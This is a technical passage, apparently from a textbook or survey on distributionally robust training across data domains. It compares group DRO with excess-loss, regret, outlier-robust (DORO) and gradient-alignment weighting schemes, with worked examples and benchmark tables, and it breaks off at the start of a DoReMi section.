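A low training loss can hide a weakness if the model has memorised the data, and a high loss can also mislead because some data are unpredictable. If a fifth of a domain's labels are wrong, or if a questionnaire is the only information about its patients, no model can bring the loss close to zero. Group DRO compares raw losses, so it keeps adding weight to such a domain as long as its loss is the highest, even if the extra weight doesn't reduce the loss. This leaves too little weight for domains where the model could still improve.

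### The two-domain example with noise

In the earlier two-domain example, a model predicts the same number $t$ for every input. The right answer is 0 in domain A, which holds 90% of the data, and 1 in domain B. Now suppose the answers in A vary at random around 0 with variance $v$. The expected loss on A becomes $t^2 + v$, while the loss on B is still $(1-t)^2$. No prediction can remove $v$, so it is A's irreducible loss.

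ERM still predicts 0.1, because the noise only adds a constant to its objective. Group DRO makes the two losses equal:

$$t^2 + v = (1-t)^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \frac{1-v}{2}, \qquad 0 \le v \le 1.$$

Without noise, this gives a prediction of 0.5, and B's loss is 0.25. At $v = 0.5$ the prediction falls to 0.25 and B's loss rises to 0.5625. At $v = 1$ the prediction is 0 and B's loss is 1, as if B had no data. Noise above that level doesn't change the prediction, because A is then the worst domain at every prediction near 0, and 0 is the best prediction for A.

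When $v$ is above 0.8, group DRO gives the small domain, B, a higher loss than ERM does. At $v = 0.9$, switching from ERM to group DRO lowers A's loss from 0.91 to 0.9025 and raises B's from 0.81 to 0.9025.

Excess loss removes the part that no model can improve. Let $L_d^* = \min_\theta L_d(\theta)$ be the lowest loss that any model in the class can achieve on domain $d$. The objective is then

$$\min_\theta \max_d \left\{ L_d(\theta) - L_d^* \right\}.$$

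In the example, $L_A^* = v$ and $L_B^* = 0$, so the excess losses are $t^2$ and $(1-t)^2$. They are equal at $t = 0.5$, no matter how noisy A is. For $v = 0.5$, the three objectives compare as follows, with the average weighted by data shares.

| Objective | $t$ | Loss on A | Loss on B | Excess loss on A | Excess loss on B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
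| Group DRO | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Worst excess loss | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The correction raises the average loss from 0.56 to 0.70 and the worst raw loss from 0.56 to 0.75. All of the increase is in domain A, whose data was already less predictable. Excess loss measures how much sharing a model with the other domains increases a domain's loss. Raw loss is still the better choice for limiting the total error that anyone faces.

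### Topic CVaR

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* when working with Yelp restaurant reviews and newswire text. News is harder to predict than reviews, so when they applied a robust objective to the raw loss, it concentrated almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories.

Their method, topic CVaR, treats topics as domains and subtracts a baseline from each topic's loss. An algorithm that groups text by the words that tend to occur together sorts the sentences into ten topics. For a sentence $x$ from topic $z$, the baselined loss is

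$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p_\theta(x),$$

where $p(x \mid z)$ is the true probability of the sentence within its topic and $p_\theta(x)$ is the model's. Averaged over the topic, this is the KL divergence from the topic's distribution to the model's. In ordinary training the subtracted term is a constant and has no effect. In robust training it differs between topics and so affects which topic counts as the worst.

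Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Oren and colleagues estimated the average loss achievable on each topic with a bigram model, which predicts each word only from the one before it. This crude model overestimates the achievable loss, but the error doesn't matter if it is the same in every topic.

At each step, the CVaR rule described earlier sets the weights using each topic's baselined loss, averaged mainly over recent steps. High ceilings on the weights could make training unstable, so Oren and colleagues capped each topic's weight at five times its share. They also kept every weight above a tenth of the topic's share.

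The main experiment used 500,000 Yelp sentences, added increasing amounts of news, and tested only on Yelp. The metric was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, so a perplexity of 32 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 32 equally likely words. An ordinary model reached 32 when trained on Yelp alone and 43 when Yelp made up 10% of the data. Topic CVaR lowered the second figure by 5.5 points, which removed half of the increase. It did almost as well as a version that used the true source of each sentence. On hotel reviews, which were in neither training source, its perplexity was about 4 points lower than that of the ordinary model.

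Oren and colleagues tested the effects of the topics and the baseline separately in two further runs. When they applied CVaR to individual sentences, perplexity exceeded 80, because the worst sentences can all be garbled ones that resemble no real test data. Grouping sentences by topic protected against this. When they kept the topics but dropped the baseline, the model still worked but became less robust as the share of news grew, so the baseline protected against a hard topic.

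The gains from topic CVaR depended on the training mixture. Adding a little news to the training data improved ordinary training's results on Yelp, and when the data were all Yelp, the most cautious setting of topic CVaR did about 2 points worse than ordinary training. Ordinary training also remained better on common news sentences.

### Minimax regret optimisation

Agarwal and Zhang (2022) developed a general theory of the same idea in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. The regret of a model on a test distribution is its loss minus the lowest loss that any model in the class achieves there. Minimax regret optimisation (MRO) minimises the highest regret over a set of possible test distributions.

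If the set contains all mixtures of the given domains, it is enough to check the domains one by one:

$$\sum_d w_d L_d(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} \sum_d w_d L_d(\theta') \;\le\; \sum_d w_d \big(L_d(\theta) - L_d^*\big) \;\le\; \max_d \big(L_d(\theta) - L_d^*\big).$$

The first inequality holds because a single model cannot do better on a mixture than a separate best model for each domain. A small excess loss on every domain therefore means a small regret on every mixture.

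Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the prediction, and that no test distribution makes an example more than $B$ times as likely as it was in training. With $n$ training examples, Agarwal and Zhang prove that with high probability the learned model $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$\max_P \mathrm{Regret}_P(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_P \mathrm{Regret}_P(\theta) + O\!\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

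apart from factors for the size of the model class and of the set. In other words, if some model is close to the best on every distribution, MRO finds one that is nearly as good.

The matching guarantee for DRO bounds only the raw loss, and the bound is the same for every domain. If two domains have the same mean but variances of 0.1 and 1, the MRO bound on squared error is close to 0.1 on the first and close to 1 on the second. The DRO bound is close to 1 on both, so it allows a poor model on the first domain, which is easier to predict.

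Regret is also easier to estimate. For squared error and a model class that contains the average of any two of its models, the last term of the bound shrinks like $B/n$, while Agarwal and Zhang show that the corresponding term for DRO can't shrink faster than about $1/\sqrt n$. Regret compares two models on the same examples, so most of the noise cancels, just as it does when a learner compares classifiers on a single noisy domain.

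Their algorithm uses the same exponential update as group DRO, with regret in place of loss. It must first fit the best model for each distribution in the set, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of distributions.

One example of the difference between loss and excess loss uses two domains. In the first, the value is always 0.1, and in the second, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model can predict only 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

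| Prediction | Loss, constant domain | Loss, random domain | Regret, constant domain | Regret, random domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

DRO chooses 0.6 because its worst loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for the alternative. This choice lowers the loss by 0.03 on a domain that is mostly noise but raises it by 0.21 on one that is perfectly predictable. DRO's worst-case regret is 0.21, compared with 0.03 for MRO.

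Minimising regret can also lead to the worse choice. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models in which one loss is slightly above 0.5, and the table uses 0.51 for it.

| Model | Loss, domain 1 | Loss, domain 2 | Regret, domain 1 | Regret, domain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0 |

MRO chooses Q, whose worst regret is 0.5. DRO chooses R, which is almost as good on domain 1 and much better on domain 2. Agarwal and Zhang call R arguably the right choice. MRO chooses Q only because the class includes P, a model that neither method would choose but whose perfect score on domain 1 gives both Q and R a large regret there. Without P, the lowest loss on domain 1 would be 0.5, R's worst regret would fall to 0.01, and MRO would choose R as well. Agarwal and Zhang note that such a perfect score may be the result of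 overfitting, in which case the regret on domain 1 isn't real.

*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) compares raw and regret objectives for principal component analysis, which summarises data by the few directions in which they vary most. In its example, a single direction can capture at most 90% of the variance in one domain and 60% in the other. Maximising the lower of the two results gives 36% in both. Minimising the worst regret gives 54% and 24%, each 36 points below that domain's maximum. As in the noisy two-domain example, the domain with the lower maximum gets the lower result under the regret objective.

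They also tested a regret objective on measurements of the carbon dioxide, water vapour and energy that ecosystems exchange with the air. Compared with pooling the data, it raised explained variance in the worst region by a median of 26% on the training regions and 17% on new ones, but lowered the average over the training regions by a median of 7.5%. Because the baseline is pooling, the gains come from using a worst-case objective and don't show that regret beats the raw version.

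### When the estimated best loss is wrong

In practice the best achievable loss $L_d^*$ is unknown, and training has to use an estimate $R_d$, often called a reference. DoReMi, for example, takes it from a reference model. Let $\delta_d = R_d - L_d^*$ be the error of the reference. In the noisy two-domain example, making the estimated excess losses equal gives

$$t = \frac{1 + \delta_A - \delta_B}{2}.$$

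If both references are too high by the same amount, the errors cancel and $t$ stays at 0.5. If only A's reference is too low, by 0.2, A appears to have more room for improvement than it does, so it gains weight. $t$ falls to 0.4, and B's true excess loss rises from 0.25 to 0.36. If only A's reference is too high, by 0.2, part of A's avoidable loss counts as noise, so $t$ rises to 0.6 and A's true excess loss rises to 0.36.

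Konti and colleagues prove the general version in their 2026 study of patients with different tests. Let $\hat\theta$ minimise the worst estimated excess loss, and let $\theta$ be any other model. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_d \{L_d(\hat\theta) - L_d^*\} &\le \max_d \{L_d(\hat\theta) - R_d\} + \delta_{\max} \\
&\le \max_d \{L_d(\theta) - R_d\} + \delta_{\max} \\
&\le \max_d \{L_d(\theta) - L_d^*\} + \delta_{\max} - \delta_{\min}.
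\end{aligned}$$

The true worst excess loss is therefore at most $\delta_{\max} - \delta_{\min}$ above its lowest possible value. This bound is small even if all the references are far off, as long as they are off by similar amounts.

Group DRO is the special case in which every reference is zero, which amounts to assuming that all domains are equally hard. The errors are then $-L_d^*$, so their spread equals the spread of the irreducible losses. By this bound, estimating references is worthwhile only if the errors in the estimates vary less across domains than the irreducible losses do. If the irreducible losses differ by 0.04 and the estimates can be wrong by 0.1, group DRO has the better guarantee.

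Errors in the reference loss are likely to be uneven when domains differ in size. A reference model trained only on a small domain will usually do worse than one that also learns from the other domains, so the reference loss is too high. The small domain then appears to have little room to improve, although it may benefit most from training with the others. Measuring the reference model's loss on its own training examples makes the reference loss too low, especially for small domains, which are easy to memorise.

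### Patients with different tests

Konti and colleagues treat each combination of medical tests as a domain. They prove that if two domains describe the same population and one has extra tests, the best achievable loss is no higher in the domain with the extra tests, because a model can ignore them. Some domains therefore have a higher loss merely because their patients had fewer tests.

They estimate each domain's reference by nested cross-validation:

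1. Divide the domain's training patients into five parts and hold one out.
2. Using only the other four parts, compare 14 candidates by their loss on patients left out of their training. The candidates range from a constant prediction to neural networks, and some of them also train on the other domains.
3. Train the best candidate on all four parts and record its losses on the held-out part.
4. Repeat for each of the five parts and average the recorded losses.
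5. Subtract a margin for uncertainty, which they obtain by recalculating the average on 4,000 random resamples of the recorded losses.

The procedure is "nested" because it chooses the candidate on some patients and scores it on others. The lowest of 14 scores is partly luck, so choosing and scoring on the same patients would make the reference too low. The margin is meant to lower the reference, because a reference that is too high would hide avoidable loss. But the margin is larger for small domains, which makes the errors uneven. In one experiment, it lowered the reference from 0.237 to 0.027 for a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, but only from 0.624 to 0.570 for a Cleveland hospital with 303.

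The model has a separate encoder for each domain, which turns each patient's tests into 64 numbers in a space shared by all domains. A final part, also shared, makes the prediction. An additional loss pulls the representations of patients with the same outcome towards the same "anchor" in this space, whatever tests they had. Konti and colleagues used three datasets.

| Dataset | Size | Prediction | Domains |
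|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES, a US health survey | 17,005 adults | cardiovascular disease | 3, by how much of the assessment people completed |
| Fed-Heart | 920 patients | heart disease | 4 hospitals |
| EMBED | 128,680 breast-exam records | breast density, in four classes | 6 combinations of image views, with 65 to 73,040 records |

They also made a version of each dataset in which no two domains share any features. They compared their method with a separate model for each domain and, where the domains shared features, with ERM and group DRO on those features alone. The other baselines were Flex-MoE, REMIND and Reweigh, three existing methods for patients with different tests. Reweigh weights each domain by the inverse of its size.

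The new method's largest reduction in worst-domain loss, 79%, comes from the EMBED version without shared features, where its loss was 1.051 and that of Reweigh, the weakest baseline, was 4.984. The reduction was 55% compared with Flex-MoE and 9% compared with separate models, though the 9% was not statistically significant. Reweigh's worst-domain accuracy was slightly higher than the new method's, 58.8% against 58.0%, so its much higher loss reflects great confidence in its wrong answers. Giving each of the four classes a probability of 25% would produce a loss of only 1.39.

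Most of the reduction in worst-domain loss came from using a worst-domain objective, not from using excess loss in particular. When Konti and colleagues trained the same architecture without anchors, the worst-domain loss was 3.217 for ERM, 1.021 for excess loss and 1.004 for plain group DRO. The references on EMBED came from a simpler procedure without nesting or a margin.

Excess loss should help when the references differ and are reliable. In the original NHANES data, the three references lie between 0.242 and 0.279, and the two objectives gave similar results. In the version without shared features, Konti and colleagues chose the features so that the references ranged from 0.251 to 0.323. Their full method had the lowest worst-domain excess loss of all the variants, but only by a small margin (0.278, against 0.284 for the next best), and they report no significance test for the difference.

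On Fed-Heart with the original features and no anchors, excess-loss training ended with a higher worst-domain excess loss than group DRO, 0.276 against 0.197. Konti and colleagues attribute this to the Swiss hospital's unreliable reference. That is plausible, but the measured excess loss also depends on that reference. Excess-loss training did better on raw loss, 0.558 against 0.589, so each objective did better on the measure that the other minimises. With only 920 patients, this comparison is weak evidence about either objective.

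Their simulations are more informative because the best achievable losses are known. They gave the largest domain very noisy tests, so its best achievable loss was 1.01, barely below the 1.10 from a constant guess. The rarest domain had the most informative tests. The table shows the worst-domain excess loss without anchors, averaged over six runs.

| Setting | ERM | Group DRO | Excess loss | Separate models |
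|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test in common, 100 patients in the rarest domain | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| One test in common, 30 patients in the rarest domain | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| No test in common, 100 patients in the rarest domain | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| No test in common, 30 patients in the rarest domain | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the first setting, group DRO brought the largest domain to within 0.02 of its best loss but left the rarest one 0.51 above its own, the same failure as in the noisy two-domain example. In the second setting, the rarest domain was so small that it also had the highest raw loss, so both objectives gave it more weight and their results were almost the same. Excess loss has a clear advantage when the domain with the highest loss is not the one with the most to gain. Even then, when the domains had no test in common, a shared model trained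 on excess loss was only as accurate as separate models.

### Outliers within a domain

A reference corrects for noise that affects a whole domain, but a few bad examples are a different problem. Suppose that 1% of the examples in a dataset have the highest losses because their labels are wrong. CVaR over individual examples, applied to the worst 5%, then gives a fifth of its weight to these mistakes. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, a 2026 paper on post-training, also warns that outliers tend to dominate the worst case.

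In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) identified sensitivity to outliers as one cause of the poor and unstable results of DRO without domain labels. They tested the explanation on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. DRO became more accurate and more stable after they removed examples with persistently high losses, and the instability returned when they flipped some of the remaining labels at random.

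Their method, also called DORO, discards a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. It assumes that the training distribution is a mixture of a clean part $P'$ and a contaminated part $\tilde P$, and minimises

$$\min_{P'} \left\{ \text{DRO loss on } P' \;:\; P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)P' + \varepsilon \tilde P \right\}$$

over the model's parameters. The inner minimum chooses the split most favourable to the model. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026), which uses the same construction to predict the time until an event, proves that for CVaR this amounts to a simple rule: keep the examples with the lowest losses, then put the weight on the worst of those. With 1,000 examples, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and CVaR over the worst fifth, the method drops the ten highest losses and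 averages the next 198.

On CelebA, worst-domain accuracy was 53.9% for ERM, 66.4% for CVaR and 72.2% for CVaR with DORO. On CivilComments, the figures were 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%. Adding DORO to CVaR raised accuracy by four to six points, with standard deviations of two to four points, so DORO probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. In the same line of research, Zhai (2025) lists as a main finding of *Contextures* that reweighting usually does not work as expected when the data distribution changes.

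A high loss is not a reliable sign of an outlier. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that DORO has no guarantee of convergence and that its filter can fail even at estimating an average. Suppose, for example, that ordinary points in 100 dimensions vary around the true mean with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. Each point then lies about 10 units from the mean, in its own direction. If a tenth of the data are outliers that all sit at one point 10 units from the true mean, they pull the estimated mean 1 unit towards themselves. The outliers are then 9 units from the estimate and the ordinary points are still about 10 units away, so the filter would discard ordinary points and keep the outliers.

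Examples from a rare but valid domain can also have the highest losses, because the model fits them poorly. The best fraction to discard on CelebA was 0.5%, or about 810 training images, and the smallest domain, blond men, has 1,387. If all 810 were images of blond men, the filter would remove nearly three fifths of the domain that robust training is meant to protect, and discarding 1% could remove all of it. Discarding 0.5% within each domain would remove only about seven images of blond men, but that requires domain labels, and DORO is designed for data without them.

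## Weighting a domain by how much it helps the others

Weighting by excess loss stops a noisy domain from taking all the weight, but it requires an estimate of the lowest loss achievable on that domain. An alternative is to look at how a training step on one domain affects the others, because the domain with the highest loss need not be the most useful one to train on. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, for example, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 1,000 problems of a single kind at a time. Training on questions about tables raised its accuracy at predicting a program's inputs or outputs by 14.6 percentage points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised it by 5.0.

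### Gradient alignment

A gradient step on domain $i$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta_\theta g_i$, where $g_i = \nabla L_i(\theta)$. To first order, the loss on domain $j$ is then

$$L_j(\theta - \eta_\theta g_i) \;\approx\; L_j(\theta) - \eta_\theta \langle g_i, g_j\rangle .$$

The inner product $\langle g_i, g_j\rangle$ estimates how much a step on $i$ lowers the loss on $j$, per unit of step size. If it is negative, the step raises the loss on $j$. The estimate is symmetric, so a step on $i$ helps $j$ as much as a step of the same size on $j$ helps $i$.

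Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss on each of three domains is half the squared distance from $\theta$ to a target. The targets are $(2, 0)$ for A, $(1.2, 1.2)$ for B and $(0, 2)$ for C. At $\theta = (0,0)$ the losses are 2.00, 1.44 and 2.00. A step of size 0.1 then has these effects:

| Step on | Inner product with A | With B | With C | Predicted fall in total loss | Actual fall | Worst-domain loss afterwards |
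|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | 2.40 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 2.02 |
| B | 2.40 | 2.88 | 2.40 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.77 |
| C | 0 | 2.40 | 4.00 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 2.02 |

Domain B has the lowest loss, but a training step on B lowers the total loss the most because B's target lies between the other two domains' targets. A step on B is also the only one that lowers the worst-domain loss. DoGE and *GRAPE* (2025) use gradient alignment to choose data mixtures for language models.

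### Common gradient descent

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, propose training on the domain whose step most reduces the sum of all the domains' losses. By the approximation above, this is the domain whose gradient has the largest inner product with the sum of the gradients. Choosing a single domain at each step would be noisy, so their algorithm, common gradient descent (CGD), shifts the weights gradually:

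$$w_d \leftarrow \frac{w_d \exp\!\big(\eta_w \langle g_d, \sum_j g_j\rangle\big)}{Z}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_d w_d\, g_d ,$$

where $Z$ makes the weights sum to one. The update has the same form as group DRO's, with a domain's helpfulness in place of its loss.

For smooth losses with bounded gradients, Piratla and colleagues prove that CGD finds a point where the gradient of the equally weighted average loss has length at most $\varepsilon$, in a number of steps that grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$. Group DRO minimizes the worst-domain loss instead of this average. In the earlier example with losses $\theta^2$ on A and $4(1-\theta)^2$ on B, the point CGD finds is near the equal-weights solution, which has a higher worst-domain loss than the group DRO solution.

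Their experiments use a modified update, because the lengths of gradients vary widely. They keep each gradient's direction but replace its length with the square root of the domain's loss:

$$w_d \leftarrow \frac{w_d \exp\!\big(\eta_w \sum_j \sqrt{L_d L_j}\,\cos(g_d, g_j)\big)}{Z} .$$

The term with $j = d$ is the domain's own loss, which is all that group DRO uses. If the gradients of different domains are orthogonal, the other terms vanish and the two algorithms are the same. They are also the same when there are only two domains, because the remaining term is equal for both and cancels. In the two-domain example, the modified update therefore settles at the group DRO solution, $\theta = 0.67$, rather than at the minimum of the average loss. The convergence proof covers only the original update.

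### Noisy, rotated and shortcut domains

Piratla and colleagues compared CGD with group DRO on three small problems, each with a linear classifier and three domains. In the noise problem, they flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the two large domains but left the test labels clean. The noisy domain always had the highest loss, so group DRO trained only on it, although all three domains followed the same rule. CGD gave the noisy domain much less weight. The variance of the learned parameters over six runs was 1.88 for group DRO and 0.32 for CGD.

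In the rotation problem, the correct boundary between the classes turns by 30 degrees from the left domain to the central one, and by another 30 degrees from the central domain to the right one. Boundaries 30 degrees apart classify a sixth of the inputs differently, and boundaries 60 degrees apart classify a third differently, so the central boundary is the best compromise. CGD trained mostly on the central domain. Group DRO trained toward the same boundary by dividing its weight equally between the left and right domains.

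The shortcut problem adds a feature that always matches the label in one large domain, matches it 60% of the time in the other large domain, and never matches it in the small domain. Group DRO balanced the domain where the feature always matches with the one where it never does, while CGD trained mostly on the domain where it matches 60% of the time.

| Problem | Training examples per domain | Worst-domain test loss, group DRO | Worst-domain test loss, CGD |
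|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 450 (noisy), 450, 100 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Rotation | 499, 499, 2 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Shortcut | 490, 490, 20 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

Sample size explains part of the gain in the rotation problem. The right domain had only two training examples, and group DRO gave them half the weight. With 499 examples in that domain, group DRO's boundary would have been much less noisy. The result shows that a large, central domain can substitute for a small, extreme one, but not that training on the centre is better when every domain has enough data.

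In the rotation problem, CGD and group DRO fitted the training data about equally well, with average training losses of 0.24 and 0.25 (Piratla, 2022, *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*), so the difference in test loss comes from which model each algorithm found. In similar experiments with images of handwritten digits, a ResNet-18 network reached zero training loss with both algorithms, but CGD's worst-domain accuracy was higher by 2.9 points with noise, 4.4 with rotation and 1.4 with a shortcut. This also departs from Zhai and colleagues' prediction for extremely wide networks.

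### Results on standard benchmarks

Piratla and colleagues also tested CGD on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and Colored MNIST. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour matches its class in about 99.9% of training images. The table gives worst-domain accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations for the last two methods. The fixed weights favour small domains.

| Dataset | ERM | Fixed weights | Group DRO | CGD |
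|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0 | 7.2 | 48.5 ± 11.5 | 65.6 ± 5.9 |
| Waterbirds | 61.2 | 86.9 | 85.0 ± 1.5 | 88.9 ± 0.8 |
| CelebA | 45.2 | 84.3 | 86.1 ± 0.9 | 90.0 ± 0.8 |
| MultiNLI | 69.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 ± 0.5 | 76.1 ± 1.5 |

CGD leads group DRO by about four points on Waterbirds and CelebA and ties with it on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy is within about a point of group DRO's on all three. However, the group DRO models that Sagawa and colleagues tuned did better on Waterbirds and CelebA than those in the table, and they also beat CGD on Waterbirds. Part of CGD's lead may therefore reflect how well each method was tuned.

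On four datasets from *WILDS*, group DRO did worse than ERM on four of five measures, and CGD avoided most of that drop in performance. For land use in satellite images, worst-region accuracy was 32.3% for ERM, 30.8% for group DRO and 32.0% for CGD. The exception was CivilComments, where ERM scored 56.0%, group DRO 70.0% and CGD 69.1%. Most of the other differences are smaller than the standard deviations, so CGD's advantage over group DRO on these datasets is plausible but not established, and CGD has no clear advantage over ERM outside CivilComments.

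### Lookahead DRO

Michel, Ruder and Yogatama (2021), in *Balancing Average and Worst-Case Accuracy in Multitask Learning*, keep the worst-case objective but apply it to the losses they expect after the next step. They build a matrix with entries

$$M_{ij} = L_i(\theta) - \lambda\,\langle g_i, g_j\rangle ,$$

the predicted loss on domain $i$ after a step of size $\lambda$ on domain $j$. The training weights $w$ then solve

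$$\min_{w \in \Delta_m}\; \max_{v \in \Delta_m}\; v^\top M w .$$

The vector $v$ picks out the domain with the highest predicted loss. Group DRO also uses $v$ to set the training weights, but Lookahead DRO uses a separate vector $w$, which can favour a different domain if training on it lowers the worst loss more. If several choices of $w$ are equally good, Lookahead DRO takes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most even weights.

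For example, suppose there are two domains, A and B, with losses of 0.60 and 0.50. Suppose also that $\lambda$ is 0.1 and that each domain's gradient has length one unless that domain has converged.

| Case | Loss on A after a step on A / on B | Loss on B after a step on A / on B | Weights on A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal gradients | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.40 | 1, 0 |
| Identical gradients | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.5, 0.5 |
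| Opposite gradients | 0.50 / 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| A has converged | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.5, 0.5 |

When the two domains' gradients are orthogonal, only training on A can lower A's loss, so the method puts all the weight on A, the worst domain. When the gradients are identical, training on either domain gives the same predicted losses, and equal weights let the model learn from both.

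If the gradients are opposite, a full step on A would swap the two losses, and a rule that always trains on the worst domain would alternate between the domains. Weights of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B bring both losses to 0.55. If A has converged, no weights can lower the worst loss, so the method weights both domains equally. This is not ideal, since the half on A has no effect, but B can still improve. Group DRO would keep all its weight on A, and neither domain would improve.

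The exact solution is very sensitive to noise. For opposite gradients, the weight on B is $\tfrac12 - (L_A - L_B)/(4\lambda)$ when this lies between 0 and 1. If the losses are equal and $\lambda = 0.01$, an error of 0.02 in their difference moves all the weight to one domain. Michel and colleagues therefore adjust the weights a little at each step with an exponential update. They recalculate the inner products only every 100 or 1,000 steps to save computation.

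They first tested Lookahead DRO on CIFAR-100, an image dataset that they divided into 20 tasks of five classes each. With a small network, it matched group DRO's worst-task accuracy without the same loss of average accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours Lookahead DRO, because they plotted each method's best test results over all settings and checkpoints, and they tried nine settings for Lookahead DRO, five for group DRO and one for equal weights. With a larger network, in which tasks compete less for parameters, the advantage disappeared.

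The larger experiment trained a language model on 39 languages. Relative perplexity is the percentage by which this model's perplexity on a language exceeds the perplexity of a model trained only on that language. The excess-loss method uses those single-language models as references.

| Method | Average perplexity | Worst perplexity | Average relative perplexity | Worst relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
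| Sampling by data share | 48.7 | 135.5 | 358% | 1,171% |
| Equal sampling | 23.9 | 48.7 | 128% | 198% |
| Group DRO | 24.5 | 35.1 | 143% | 287% |
| Excess loss | 23.9 | 50.7 | 127% | 169% |
| Lookahead DRO | 23.6 | 55.5 | 126% | 192% |

Lookahead DRO has the best averages, but its average perplexity is only 0.3 lower than that of equal sampling. Its worst perplexity is higher than that of every method except sampling by data share. Group DRO is best on worst perplexity and excess loss is best on worst relative perplexity, though excess loss required 39 extra models. Michel and colleagues selected each model by its average validation loss, which may have hidden some worst-case gains. The experiment gives little reason to prefer Lookahead DRO to equal sampling for protecting the worst language.

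### Where gradient alignment misleads

Small batches can make domains look unrelated or opposed when they are not. Suppose two domains have the same true gradient, of length 1, and batch noise adds an independent random vector of length 3 to each measurement. In a model with many parameters, the two noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the measured cosine is about $1/(1+9) = 0.1$ instead of 1. Noise also increases a gradient's inner product with itself, here from 1 to 10, so the original CGD update would give more weight to domains with noisy gradients.

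Bui, Yao and Wang (2026), in *GRAIN*, show how common false conflicts can be. They fine-tuned a text network on a small dataset and split each batch at random into two halves. Both halves came from the same distribution, so any opposition between their gradients was noise. The halves had opposing gradients of small average length in 43.2% of steps in a failed run, and in 12.4% of steps in a successful run with a different random seed.

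Large steps undermine the first-order approximation. *Harmony in Diversity* proves a bound on the error, which depends on how fast the affected domain's gradient can change. If $K$ is the largest rate of change along the step, *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) shows that the predicted sign is reliable when

$$|\langle g_i, g_j\rangle| > \frac{K \eta_\theta}{2}\,\|g_i\|^2 .$$

In the three-domain example, $K$ is 1, and a step on B lowers A's loss only if the step size is below 1.67. At 1.67 the model overshoots to $(2, 2)$, where A's loss is back at 2.00. Fan, Grangier and Ablin (2024) add in *Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing* that errors can build up, because bad weights lead to a worse model, which produces worse weights. They average the weights over time to limit this.

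Differences in gradient length also cause a problem. If two domains' gradients point the same way but one is ten times as long, the longer gradient's inner product with itself is 100 times as large as the shorter one's. Piratla and colleagues rescale the gradients for this reason, and Michel and colleagues set one gradient in each inner product to length one. But rescaling discards information, and when only directions count, a domain that has almost converged can look as useful as one with much left to learn.

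Even an accurate inner product between gradients describes only one training step. Yang and colleagues trained language models on six kinds of reasoning, choosing what to sample based on gradient alignment and how much the model was currently learning from each domain. With one model, accuracy over the six averaged 33.9%, compared with 31.8% for equal sampling and 32.1% without the alignment term. The method sampled mathematics less because its gradients aligned weakly, and often negatively, with those of the other domains. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark was still slightly higher than with equal sampling (60.1% versus 59.6%), and with a second model the gap was larger (46.9% versus 41.9%). Training on the other domains apparently helped mathematics over the whole run in a way that single-step alignment did not predict.

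## Choosing pretraining data with DoReMi

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to search for a pretraining mixture using only two small models. They ran group DRO on one of them, then used the resulting domain weights to sample the training data for a model about 30 times larger. They used excess losses so that noisy domains would not get all the weight.

### The three steps

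DoReMi starts from a dataset with named domains and a starting mixture, such as the dataset's default proportions.

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on the starting mixture.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO, using its excess loss over the reference model, and average the domain weights over all the training steps.
3. Sample a new dataset according to the averaged weights, and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

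In the second step, every batch draws all domains with equal probability, whatever the starting mixture. For each domain $d$, the algorithm calculates

$$\lambda_d = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d} \max\{\ell_{\theta,j} - \ell_{\text{ref},j},\; 0\},$$

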